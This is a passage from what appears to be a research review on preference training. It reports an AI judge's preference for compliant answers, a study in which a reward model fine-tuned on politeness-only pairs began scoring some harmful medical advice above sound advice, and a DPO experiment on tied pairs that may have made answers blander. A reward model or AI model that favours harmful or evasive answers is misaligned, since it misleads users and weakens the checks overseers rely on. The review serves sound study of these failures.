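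However, the judge wasn't cautious in general. Where people had split over whether to answer, it preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. None of these results shows whether a trained model would decline to take a side on a contested question, the kind of hedging with the least evidence of the three.

### Training on pairs of equal quality

None of these papers compares a model trained on close pairs with one trained on clear pairs to see which is blander, but two experiments come near to this.

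*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) studies what happens when a reward model learns to prefer harmful advice. As a control, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the politer answer was always chosen. Before fine-tuning, politeness had barely affected its scores. This control closely resembles a dataset of close pairs in which manner decides every choice.

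They then tested the reward model on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice. Its average score gap in favour of the sound answer fell from 37.1 to 3.0, and the share of pairs in which it scored the harmful answer higher rose from zero to 9.5%. Much of the fall in the average gap reflects a change of scale, because the standard deviation of the gaps also fell, from 13.3 to 2.3. The errors are harder to explain that way, and they suggest that a reward model can become worse at judging substance when every label depends on manner.

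But the versions trained to prefer harmful advice had similarly compressed scores, so any narrow fine-tuning may have this effect. On a separate set of 800 pairs about open-ended questions, the politeness version made almost no mistakes. Puri and Prakash didn't test whether that version also came to prefer vague or evasive answers.

In the other experiment, Pang and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 on tied pairs, which slightly lowered its win rate whether both responses were good or both were bad. The drop could mean that the answers became blander or just that the labels were noise. If the answers did become blander, an AI judge that favours vague text might not detect it.
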